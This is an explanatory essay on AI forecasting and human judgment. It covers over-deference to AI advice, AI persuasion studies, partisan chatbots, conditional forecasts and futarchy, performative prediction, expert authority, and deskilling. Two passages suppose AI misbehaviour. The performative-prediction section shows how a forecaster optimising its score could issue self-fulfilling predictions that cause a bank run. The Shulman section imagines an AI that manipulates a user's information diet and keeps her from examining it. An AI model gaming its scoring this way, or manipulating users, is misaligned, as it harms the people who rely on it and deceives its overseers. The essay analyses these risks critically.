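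The effect is small, but it appeared under conditions that should have prevented it. Participants made their own decision before they saw the AI's, earned money for correct answers, and knew exactly what the AI was missing. However, they received no feedback between rounds, so they couldn't discover that they were deferring too much.

Misjudging how much weight to give AI advice would be less of a problem if good reasoning raised trust and bad reasoning lowered it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Most participants could not solve the problems themselves, so they had to decide whether to believe the AI. Each of the five groups had only 25 people.

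| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| A case for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| A case for and a case against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the model's full reasoning accepted more of its right answers and no more of its wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that the reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The one-sided case does seem to persuade people somewhat indiscriminately, and the case for and against seems to help them most in spotting errors. But each percentage comes from about a hundred judgments, so a difference of 7 points between two groups could easily be due to chance.

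However, when participants in the same experiment rated the model's full reasoning as helpful, they accepted its answer 87% of the time, and 44% of the answers they accepted were wrong. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports a similar problem with deliberately flawed reasoning. Participants who missed the flaw trusted the model about as much as they did when the reasoning was sound, and their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with its verdict.

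In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) want to discourage people from asking AI systems for reasons at all. They argue that text resembling human deliberation makes a system look like a thinker, and that people then defer to it if they also believe it knows more than they do. They have not tested this themselves, but they cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to check the source. The donor is probably no more likely to open many of the 212 sources behind her forecast.

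Hiding the explanation would be a mistake in her case, however, because it was the explanation that let her notice that the 7% referred to respiratory infections in general and that part of it might reflect the difficulty of counting colds. A more modest remedy would be to also show the strongest case against the forecast.

### Persuasive whether or not it is right

An AI that tries to change someone's mind can do much more than attach an explanation to an answer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main design, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again.

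The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Extra coaching, in which debaters could practise against the AI, narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.

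The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The average number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

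False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants rarely noticed them. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot.

Deferring to an AI forecaster makes sense only if people trust it for being accurate. If they trust whichever system supplies the most claims, a developer can win their trust without improving the system's forecasts. Suppose two systems have the same Brier score, but one backs each forecast with forty claims and the other with five. The first will probably convince more people, although its forecasts deserve no more weight. Most readers won't know if some of the forty claims are false.

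A public track record offers some protection against being misled, because a persuasive explanation can't improve it. A donor who adopts the 7% because the system has scored well is relying on its accuracy, whereas a less accurate system could have impressed her with an equally persuasive explanation.

These experiments probably overstate how much one conversation changes people's beliefs. The participants were paid volunteers, and opinions about policy depend on values as well as facts. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. But people who talk to the same AI every day may not have time to return to their earlier views.

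### Choosing an adviser that agrees

Outside experiments, people choose which AI to ask, and many might want one that protects their beliefs without admitting it. Few would knowingly buy propaganda, as Carl Shulman told 80,000 Hours, and even the Soviet Union's party newspaper was called *Pravda*, which means "truth".

Shulman describes how a believer might talk herself into using an AI to protect her faith. She starts from the premise that her religion is certainly true, notices that people who consult a supposedly honest AI tend to lose their faith, and concludes that something must be wrong with it. She then asks a different AI to help her stay faithful by managing what she reads and whom she talks to. One of the second AI's first tasks would be to stop her thinking about how it had been set up. If it were also a companion she talked to all day, it could shape her social life as well as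 her opinions.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, thought that most people he knows would find this creepy, and that only a minority are committed enough to a religion or party to want it. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) offers some early evidence from how people use chatbots to settle factual disputes. It collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that users of the social network X made to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Republicans were more likely to ask Grok, which its maker has promoted as "not woke", and Democrats were more likely to ask Perplexity. People's reactions also split along party lines when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

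The split shows that people already associate chatbots with political sides, but not that they want to hear falsehoods. Republicans may sincerely believe that Grok is more accurate. People also don't seem to ignore chatbots from the other side. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*, gave 705 Americans access to left-leaning and right-leaning versions of the same model. They restricted each version to news sources from one side and told it to reflect that side's principles. Participants rated their trust in political headlines, questioned a chatbot about them, and rated the headlines again.

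Accurate fact-checks raised trust in true headlines and lowered trust in false ones, even when the chatbot's politics differed from the participant's. The chatbot's politics mattered mainly for true headlines that favoured the other side, where participants' trust rose less if the chatbot also seemed to be on that side. Its politics made no difference for false headlines. But participants also changed their ratings when the chatbot was wrong or could not reach a conclusion.

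*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) is less encouraging. In its experiment with 2,144 people, chatbots that appeared politically biased were worse at talking participants out of misconceptions. The two results are compatible, since a biased chatbot can lose some influence and still have plenty left. Participants in the larger of He and colleagues' two experiments also had to use both chatbots. Those in the smaller experiment could choose, as people can at home, where a Republican may avoid the left-leaning chatbot.

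A partisan adviser could therefore do good or harm, depending on whether its answers are accurate. A Republican might more readily believe that his party's tariff would probably raise prices if he got that forecast from Grok rather than Perplexity, but he would probably believe a false answer from Grok too.

### Advisers that a state imposes

Shulman worries more about governments that choose the adviser for everyone. He says that managing information to shape people's loyalties is already official doctrine in North Korea and China. A ruling party could score its members' loyalty and train an AI to raise the scores. The highest scorers would sincerely believe whatever the party said, even when its position changed, and some of them would eventually run the country.

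This could entrench a regime's views by removing the people who might have changed them. Shulman's example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who rose to the top of the Soviet system while thinking much of it was terrible. Someone like him with AI advisers built to produce loyalty might never have developed those doubts, or might have revealed them early and not been promoted.

The rulers could lose touch with reality too. Shulman imagines Iran's clerics noticing that some AIs weaken their users' faith and others strengthen it. They would prefer the second kind and use it themselves. If they also competed to appear the most devout, each round of choices could make the leadership more extreme. Such a government would struggle to use an accurate forecaster, because it would have taught its officials to reject the forecasts it most needed.

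He has no complete solution. Researchers could explain the danger to authoritarian leaders, who may not want to delude themselves even if they are happy to delude others. Companies in freer countries could refuse to supply their most powerful models for this purpose, but that won't help if a dictatorship can download an equally good open model.

Even so, Shulman expects accuracy to win overall, partly because people prefer an honest source when they can clearly tell which source is honest. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study mostly couldn't tell, at least during a conversation, so his optimism depends on public scores or trusted checkers making the difference obvious. Those work best on questions that resolve soon, so an adviser could have an excellent score and still distort its answers about whether a user's religion or party will flourish over the next fifty years.

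## Can forecasts guide choices that change the outcome?

The donor learns from the 7% forecast how likely colds are to halve, but she has to decide whether to give money. De Neufville points out that a probability for a single outcome is hard to act on. A decision-maker also needs to know why the outcome is likely, what would make it more or less so, and how the alternatives compare.

She could ask for a conditional forecast, which is the probability of an outcome if some other event or choice occurs. Suppose the AI forecaster gives a 20% chance that colds will halve if the project raises another $1 billion, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Most of that difference could be due to the result of an early trial. Donors will probably give another billion only if the trial goes well, and a good trial would raise the chances even if the extra money achieved nothing. So she might be wrong to conclude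 that the money would quadruple the project's chances.

Using forecasts to make choices raises two other problems. If many people believe a forecast, their responses can change the outcome, and even a perfect forecast does not determine which outcomes are worth wanting.

### The better candidate can have the worse forecast

Suppose a party has to nominate either X or Y for president. It tends to choose X during an economic crisis and Y in calmer times.

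| Candidate | Chance of winning in a crisis | Chance of winning otherwise | Share of the candidate's nominations that come in a crisis | Conditional forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 40% | 90% | 85% |
| Y | 95% | 50% | 10% | 54.5% |

The forecast for X is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%, and the forecast for Y is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 50% = 54.5%. Both are correct, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would give them. But Y is more likely to win whether or not there is a crisis, so a party that picked the higher number would nominate the weaker candidate. X's forecast is high only because he is usually nominated during a crisis, which helps his party. If the chance of a crisis is 50% regardless of the nominee, X would win 65% of the time and Y 72.5%.

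*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* has a similar example in a footnote. An AI might give Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez a 90% chance of winning the presidency if the Democrats nominate her, and Gavin Newsom only 50%. It might reason that Democrats would nominate a socialist only in an economic crisis, for which voters would blame Trump. Newsom could still be the stronger candidate in any given situation.

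The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, compares this to a common mistake in medicine. People with high levels of vitamin D are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be thinner and richer and to smoke less. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk only a little, if at all. A conditional forecast gives P(A | B), the chance of A when one observes B, but a decision-maker needs P(A | do(B)), the chance of A when someone brings B about.

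The hidden cause can also be the decision-maker's own state of mind. Dynomight imagines asking how likely nuclear war is if Donald Trump orders the US military to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The order should raise the forecast, partly because American and Russian forces might clash, but also because it would reveal that Trump was in an aggressive mood and might do other dangerous things. Someone advising him on the no-fly zone would want to leave out the part of the increase that comes from his mood, because his mood is the same whether or not he gives the order.

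*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* makes the related argument that choosing policies by conditional forecasts favours those that signal strength, even when they do harm. For example, if only thriving companies build extravagant headquarters, a company's forecast profits will be higher if it builds one than if it doesn't, and a board that followed the forecast would waste the company's money.

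### Why markets struggle to score the causal question

A conditional prediction market takes bets on an outcome and refunds them unless some condition is met. A political party could run one market on whether candidate X would win if nominated and another on candidate Y, then nominate the one with the higher price. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed governing countries with markets like these, a system he calls futarchy. But bets on X are refunded unless the party nominates him, so bettors have no reason to consider how he would do in situations where the party wouldn't nominate him.

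Dynomight gives a short proof that no change to the payouts can fix this. Suppose two bettors agree about what could happen when bets count, but disagree about what would have happened when the market refunds bets. They expect the same payment from any bet under any payout formula, so they will bid the same amount. Yet they disagree about the effect of the decision, so the price can't reflect what both of them believe about it.

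Letting the market make the decision doesn't remove the problem. In another of Dynomight's examples, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. After a week of betting, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 for heads, and refunds bets on the other coin. Someone who expects the truth about B to come out during the week should pay almost a dollar for a bet on B. If B always lands heads, she wins. If it always lands tails, its price collapses, the organiser flips A, and she gets her money back. B therefore gets the higher price, although A is more likely to land heads.

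Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* describes how someone ran this as a real market and revealed the truth about B a day before the end. Traders bid B far above A before the reveal, but the closing prices reflected the truth. Hanson argues that the bias arises only when new information comes out after traders set a price and the decision depends on that information. To avoid it, he recommends announcing a decision just before making it and letting people with inside information trade. If the organiser doesn't know when she will want to decide, she can run a new market at each possible moment, with waiting as one of the options.

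This would work for X and Y. If the party waited until everyone knew whether there was a crisis, the prices for X and Y would be either 90 and 95 cents or 40 and 50 cents, and Y's would be higher in both cases. It would work less well for the no-fly zone, since a president is unlikely to let his aides bet on his intentions in a confrontation with Russia.

Hanson also thinks the bias is usually too small to change the decision. *Decision Selection Bias* gives an example in which a company should dismiss its chief executive but conditional prices favour keeping him. The example took some effort to construct, and it assumes that the board knows exactly what the company would be worth either way while traders know only the range. In most of the other cases he tried, prices favoured the right decision. But a party choosing a candidate wouldn't know whether its own case was an exception.

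Random decisions offer a more reliable solution. If the party tossed a coin to choose its candidate, the nomination would carry no information about the economy, and the conditional forecasts would be 65% and 72.5%. Few people would want to choose a president this way, so Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that a market would otherwise accept. He acknowledges that this helps only with estimates of what happens without a proposal, and that estimates of what happens with it could still be biased. Another limit, raised in a discussion of *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, is that randomising works only for decision-makers who agree to it. For example, someone who wants to know what would happen if Apple sued him can't make Apple decide at random.

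### Asking the AI for the causal answer

An AI forecaster doesn't need a payout, so Alexander suggests asking it the causal question, even though nobody could properly grade the answer. After seeing a draft of his essay, FutureSearch added causal conditional forecasts as a feature.

This is probably the best option available to an ordinary user. The party could ask for all four chances in the table and would see that Y was better in both situations. It could also ask the AI what else would probably be true if the party nominated X. If the AI answered that there would probably be a crisis, the party would know to distrust the 85%.

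However, the AI's track record is much weaker evidence for these answers. FutureEval can score a forecast that Y will win, but if the party nominates Y, nobody will find out how X would have done. An AI could predict elections very well because it notices signs of a crisis, and still estimate poorly what difference a candidate makes. A company that slanted only its AI's causal answers would also be less likely to be caught than one that slanted ordinary forecasts.

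Randomised experiments could provide a partial record of how well an AI forecasts the effects of choices. If researchers give a nasal spray to a random half of the volunteers in a trial, the difference in colds between the halves shows the spray's effect, and an AI could forecast that difference before the trial ended. Campaigns could test forecasts about advertisements by running the advertisements in randomly chosen towns. After a few hundred such experiments, users would know how well the AI predicted the effects of sprays and advertisements, but much less about its causal forecasts for nominations and wars, which nobody can assign at random.

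### Forecasts that cause what they predict

If the donor reads that the project has a 7% chance of success and keeps her money, the chance hardly changes. But if every donor in the country did the same, the project would close, and a 7% forecast that had assumed continued funding would be too high. A forecast is self-influencing when making it known changes the chance of what it predicts. Even a private forecast can be self-influencing if its reader controls the outcome, as when a couple who hear that they will probably divorce may stop trying so hard to stay together.

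Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing if the published forecast is under 30%. If the forecast is 30% or more, depositors panic and withdraw their money, and the chance rises to 90%. Forecasts of 2% and 90% would both be accurate, so the forecaster's choice between them determines whether the bank is likely to survive. An auditor who compared the forecasts with the outcomes would find nothing wrong in either case.

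Warnings can have the opposite problem. Suppose an epidemic has an 80% chance of spreading, but a published forecast of 50% or more makes people so careful that the chance falls to 10%. A forecast of 80% would then be too high. If the forecaster corrects it to 10%, people relax and the chance goes back to 80%, so no number she could publish would be accurate.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general theory of predictions that influence their targets. One of its examples is a lender that considers an applicant risky and charges him a high interest rate, which makes him more likely to default. The paper calls a predictive model "performatively stable" if it is the best fit to the outcomes it helps to produce. For a single published probability, this means a number that is still correct after people have reacted to it, which mathematicians call a fixed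 point. The bank has fixed points at 2% and 90%, and the epidemic has none.

Economists studied this question in the 1950s. As *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later overview subtitled *Past and Future*, recounts, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked in 1954 when a public prediction could still come true. They found that a fixed point always exists if the outcome responds continuously to the prediction, without sudden jumps. The epidemic has none because the public's behaviour changes abruptly at 50%. If the chance instead fell in a straight line, from 80% when the published forecast was 0% to 10% when it was 100%, the accurate forecast q would satisfy

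q = 0.8 − 0.7q,

which gives 47%. A forecaster could find this number by trial and error. If she published 80%, the chance would become 24%. If she then published 24%, it would become 63%, and the next steps would be 36% and 55%, moving closer to 47% each time. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeatedly refitting a model to its own results settles down in this way if the world responds gently enough and the measure of error meets certain conditions. Otherwise it can go on forever, as it would with the original epidemic, where the chance switches between 80% and 10%.

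The public may care more about preventing an epidemic than about getting an accurate forecast, though. Publishing 47% leaves a 47% chance of an epidemic, while publishing 100% would reduce it to 10%. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes predicting events accurately from steering them, and notes that doctors predict illnesses partly to prevent them. But a health agency that published 100% would be lying, and people would take its next warning less seriously if they noticed that the epidemics it called certain seldom happened. The agency would do better to publish two numbers, 80% if people carry on as normal and 10% if they take precautions.

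### What a good score rewards

The Brier score normally rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe, but the proof of this assumes that they can't affect the event. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most research on scoring makes this assumption, and a paper from 1956 stated it outright.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study what happens without it. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether there will be a run on a bank, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability q, the chance of a run becomes

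p = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

There are three accurate forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected Brier score is still p(1 − p) + (q − p)², but the event's probability, p, now depends on the forecast, q.

| Announced chance of a run | Resulting chance | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
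| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

An AI that aimed only for a good Brier score, which doesn't count depositors' losses, would announce that a bank run was certain. This would frighten enough depositors to make a run almost certain, and events that are almost certain are easy to score well on. The exaggeration would worsen its score by only 0.003, because the Brier score penalises small errors very lightly.

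Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule of the usual kind has this weakness. Even when exactly one accurate forecast exists, a different one can score better, and under fairly mild assumptions one almost always does. If raising a yes-or-no forecast by 10 percentage points raises the real chance by only 1 point, the forecast with the best expected score can still be wrong by up to 5 points. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that ordinary scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating events.

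These results describe a forecaster that can predict its own influence and use it to improve its score. Today's AI forecasters have little opportunity to learn to do this. Developers train and test them largely on past events, whose outcomes no forecast can change, and a tournament forecast about an election in Nepal is unlikely to sway many voters there. The danger will grow if millions of people follow one company's forecasts and the company trains its system on whether those forecasts come true. The system might then learn to make confident forecasts that frighten depositors, even if nobody at the company intended it.

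### Possible remedies

One response is to design a better scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for questions with two possible outcomes, a rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accuracy as desired if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But the rewards for accuracy then have to vary enormously. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for an accurate forecast near two thirds and only a few cents for one near one half, and an AI trained this way might forecast badly near one half. When several forecasts would be accurate, the rule would also still favour either the highest or the lowest, so it could still reward a forecast that causes a bank run. They prove that no rule can bring the best-scoring forecast this close to accuracy for questions with three or more outcomes. Chan offers a simpler set of rules for two outcomes, in a model that also includes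 audits.

A more practical approach is to change the training so that developers adjust each forecast to fit an outcome they treat as given, without rewarding the AI for how its forecast affected that outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods of this kind lead to accurate forecasts and give the system no incentive to choose one accurate forecast over another. The system's starting point determines which one it reaches, so a system that began during a panic might go on predicting bank runs correctly. Developers may also be reluctant to use these methods because companies compete on scores, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that stable predictions can score far worse than the best-scoring ones.

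Prediction markets also offer some protection. If each trader makes up only a small part of the market, none can gain much by moving the price to influence the event, and the market price ends up close to an accurate forecast. This protection would be weaker if one company's AI controlled most of the traders.

Some researchers would instead have the AI forecast what would happen if nobody read its forecast. For the epidemic, that forecast would be 80%, which is what a government needs to know before deciding whether to act. To score such forecasts, developers would have to withhold some at random and see what happened. This would do little harm for questions about film awards, but few governments would agree to have epidemic warnings withheld at random.

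Publishing a separate forecast for each possible reaction, as the health agency could, seems the best choice for most public warnings because it gives people what they need to decide without the forecaster having to guess how they will respond. But only one of the reactions will happen, so the other forecasts will never be scored, just as nobody finds out how the losing nominee would have done. It also doesn't settle which forecast the newspaper should put in its headline when either would be accurate if printed. Everyone would prefer the bank to survive, but if a forecast could tip an election either way, people would disagree about which one to print.

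### Forecasts leave open what is worth wanting

In Alexander's example, an AI gives a couple an 85% chance of divorce within five years if they marry. Many people would call off the wedding, but someone who wanted children soon and thought a few good years were worth a divorce might go ahead. People can accept the same forecast and choose differently because their priorities differ. Voters' priorities differ too, which is why Alexander would have the AI help them compare a JD Vance presidency with a Gavin Newsom one instead of naming a candidate.

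*Futarchy* proposes a constitution based on a similar division, which Hanson sums up as "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and officials would calculate it after the fact. The measure could start from national income and also account for health, leisure, inequality and the environment. Speculators would bet on how high it would be with and without each proposed policy. A policy would become law whenever market prices clearly indicated that it would raise the measure.

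Hanson argues that governments, including democratic ones, often adopt policies that hurt almost everyone, despite earlier objections from people who understood the subject. Putting these experts in charge wouldn't help, because they might serve themselves and would soon stop being the people who knew most. A betting market pays anyone who can correct its price and takes money from those who overestimate what they know. Hanson notes that orange juice futures have improved on government weather forecasts. In an interview with Clearer Thinking, he describes democracy as a system for combining values and information, and says he would replace only the part that combines information.

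AI forecasters could take over much of the speculators' work, but the representatives' job would be just as hard. Suppose a road-building programme would add $1 billion a year to national income and cause 50 extra deaths. If the official measure valued a life at $10 million, the programme would pass, and at $30 million it would fail. Forecasts can't determine which value is right. Representatives already make such choices, often without admitting it, so a public measure would be an improvement in some ways. But they would have to make them in advance, for policies nobody had thought of yet. If they left privacy out of the measure, the market would approve any law that sacrificed privacy for a small gain in income. People often discover what they value only when they see a particular proposal, which might already be law by then.

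### "What makes you boss?"

Suppose an AI forecaster could also judge values well and knew which policies were best. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, argues that this still wouldn't give it the right to decide. He calls the step from "I know best" to "I should rule" the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor usually knows better than her patient what treatment he needs, but her right to operate on him comes mainly from his consent. Most citizens never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis, and Estlund denies that expertise alone can provide one.

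Estlund's reason is that people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. If Catholics were right about God and about what follows for the law, and knowing best were enough to justify ruling, they would be entitled to rule everybody who mistakenly doubts them. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he says the argument gets no better if we replace the Catholics with economists. He thinks political power needs a justification acceptable to all reasonable points of view, including some mistaken ones. He excludes only views that are crazy or vicious, such as the belief that one race should rule another.

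In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), the economist Bryan Caplan replied that "because I know best", if true, is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test came close to assuming that democracy was right. According to *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, the political philosopher Jason Brennan argues that uninformed and irrational voters shouldn't have power over other people. His argument doesn't require that experts be entitled to that power.

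AI forecasters, unlike the Catholics, can have a public track record. Atheists and believers can both check whether a system predicted recessions better than its rivals, so its forecasting skill might pass Estlund's test even though an economist's claim to know best wouldn't. But a record can show only that the system predicts events well, not that it weighs liberty against safety correctly, because no outcome resolves that question.

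*Authority and Expertise* raises the more practical objection that an expert's instructions help people only if they can identify the right instructions more easily than they could judge the matter themselves. It argues that citizens in a divided society have reason to follow different experts, so no expert has authority over everyone. This objection would be much weaker for forecasts, though no weaker for values, if AI forecasters built by rival groups gave the same answers and people had good reason to think those groups were independent.

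Accuracy still matters in politics. Estlund points out that tossing a coin would be as fair as an election, since everyone would have the same influence, but nobody would accept it as a way to make laws. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer shouldn't free a prisoner merely because he thinks the jury made a mistake, partly because trials are reasonably good at finding the truth. A legislature could use AI forecasts while keeping its authority, just as juries listen to forensic scientists without letting them decide the verdict. By Estlund's reasoning, the legislature might deserve obedience slightly more if its decisions improved.

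### Who chooses the outcomes?

Someone still has to decide which outcomes to forecast. If the AI told a voter only that one candidate would bring a recession and the other a boom, she might vote for the second candidate without learning that this candidate would also probably double the prison population. The choice of outcomes could decide her vote even if every forecast she read was accurate and unbiased.

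Forecasters also favour outcomes that a fixed rule can resolve. Court records can show whether a couple divorced within five years, but no comparable record shows whether the marriage was good. Governments publish official statistics on national income, while trust between neighbours is measured at best by an occasional survey. People who choose by comparing forecasts may therefore give too much weight to whatever is easy to count.

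Cheap forecasts let people choose which outcomes to have forecast. If each forecast costs $8, a voter could get forecasts of ten outcomes under each of two candidates for $160, and a newspaper could pay for hundreds. The newspaper could ask each party which outcomes matter most and publish forecasts of all of them under both candidates. Most voters, though, will probably just ask a chatbot how they should vote, in which case the company that makes the chatbot will have decided which outcomes they consider.

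## What would be lost if most people stopped working questions out?

A voter who lets a chatbot choose which outcomes to compare and estimate how likely each one is has little left to work out. If the forecasts are good, she may well vote better than before. But people who work questions out also help others. They keep up skills that somebody may need when the AI is wrong, they uncover facts that forecasters use, and they don't all make the same mistakes. Some of them also know enough to challenge a government. Reporters, analysts and opposition politicians do much more of this than the average voter, so the loss would be greatest if they stopped.

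### Skills that fade without practice

The best-known evidence that people lose skills to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors, with an average of almost 28 years' experience, at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could see how the same doctors did without it. In the three months before AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI.

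However, other things besides the AI changed between the two periods the study compared. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the centres did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. Adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't remove the drop, but the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking for adenomas.

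Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. That gap could be due to chance. If it is real, either the doctors lost a lot of skill within weeks or something else lowered detection both with and without AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also advised against blaming AI alone.

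A later study found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. In Pedersen, Mori and colleagues' *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), 13 Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
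|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. But the study was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about another colonoscopy study, calls that study's results a reassuring signal.

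Spotting polyps is also quite unlike judging whether a ceasefire will hold, and studies of writing are somewhat closer. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) describe an experiment in which most people who had written essays with a language model couldn't quote from them afterwards. When they later wrote unaided, they did worse than people who had never used the model. Kallel and El Louadi consider this weak evidence because the study was small and short. *Agentivism* (2026) reports that learners can write stronger essays with AI without gaining any more knowledge. The donor might likewise give a fluent account of why colds probably won't halve by 2040, but be no better at judging the next question.

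She hasn't lost much, though, since she would never have spent weeks studying rhinoviruses. People have let many skills lapse without harm, such as navigating by the stars, and forecasting might be another. Still, somebody has to check the forecaster. Anyone with a list of forecasts and outcomes can calculate a Brier score, but nobody can score the 7% until 2040. To judge it sooner, someone has to notice problems such as the switch from colds to respiratory infections in general, and people mostly learn to do that by making forecasts.

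A society may need only a few thousand people who can work out forecasts themselves, but they have to start as beginners. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites a model in which firms that automate entry-level work prevent experts from passing on what they know to novices. If clients buy only AI forecasts, fewer young analysts will get paid practice. But forecasting tournaments could survive as a hobby, just as people still play chess although computers beat them.

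Lange argues that users who weigh an AI's verdict alongside their own reasons will keep more of their expertise, because they stay engaged. This may reduce accuracy. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, especially at making decisions. Separating practice from decisions would be better. A ministry's analysts could write down their own forecasts before seeing the AI's, and have both scored, while the minister acts on whichever has the better record.

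### Facts that nobody collects

AI forecasters depend on information that people gather. The system that worked through Ethiopian election results could do so only because officials had counted and published the votes. The Hindustan Times expects people to keep collecting information in the real world while AIs take over more of the work of combining it.

People often produce information because they are working on a question themselves. Programmers used to post their problems on the website Stack Overflow, where others could read the answers years later. According to Kallel and El Louadi, researchers found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Programmers presumably still had problems, but many solved them privately with a chatbot, where nobody else could read the solutions. Kallel and El Louadi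 caution that some discussion may have moved to places researchers can't see, such as company wikis.

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models people who can learn by traditional methods or use AI, which can be cheaper but neglects rare knowledge. In the model, when AI was 20% cheaper, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times further from the truth than when there was no discount.

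Acemoglu and colleagues have a model in which public knowledge can disappear completely. They separate general knowledge that is useful to everyone, such as how shares and bonds behave, from specific knowledge about one person's situation, such as when she will need her savings. They assume that specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, just as a list of symptoms is little use to a doctor who knows nothing about disease.

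People who study their own situation gain both specific knowledge about it and general knowledge. The specific knowledge benefits them, but the general knowledge they contribute mostly benefits others, so they don't consider it when deciding how hard to study. If an AI then gives everyone good personal advice, their decisions improve and they gain less from studying, so they study less. This is reasonable for each person, but it means they pass on less new general knowledge to the next generation.

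Meanwhile, old knowledge goes out of date as markets and diseases change. If X is the precision of general knowledge (1 divided by its average squared error), N is the precision that people's studying adds, and D is the squared error that a changing world adds, then

next X = 1 / (1/(X + N) + D).

Suppose X and N are both 4 and D is 1/8. Studying raises the precision to 8 and change brings it back to 4, so knowledge holds steady. If AI leads people to study less and N falls to 1, the next generation starts with a precision of only 3.1. If N then stayed at 1, knowledge would settle at about 2.4. But N keeps falling in the model, because people who understand less about the world in general gain less from studying their own situation.

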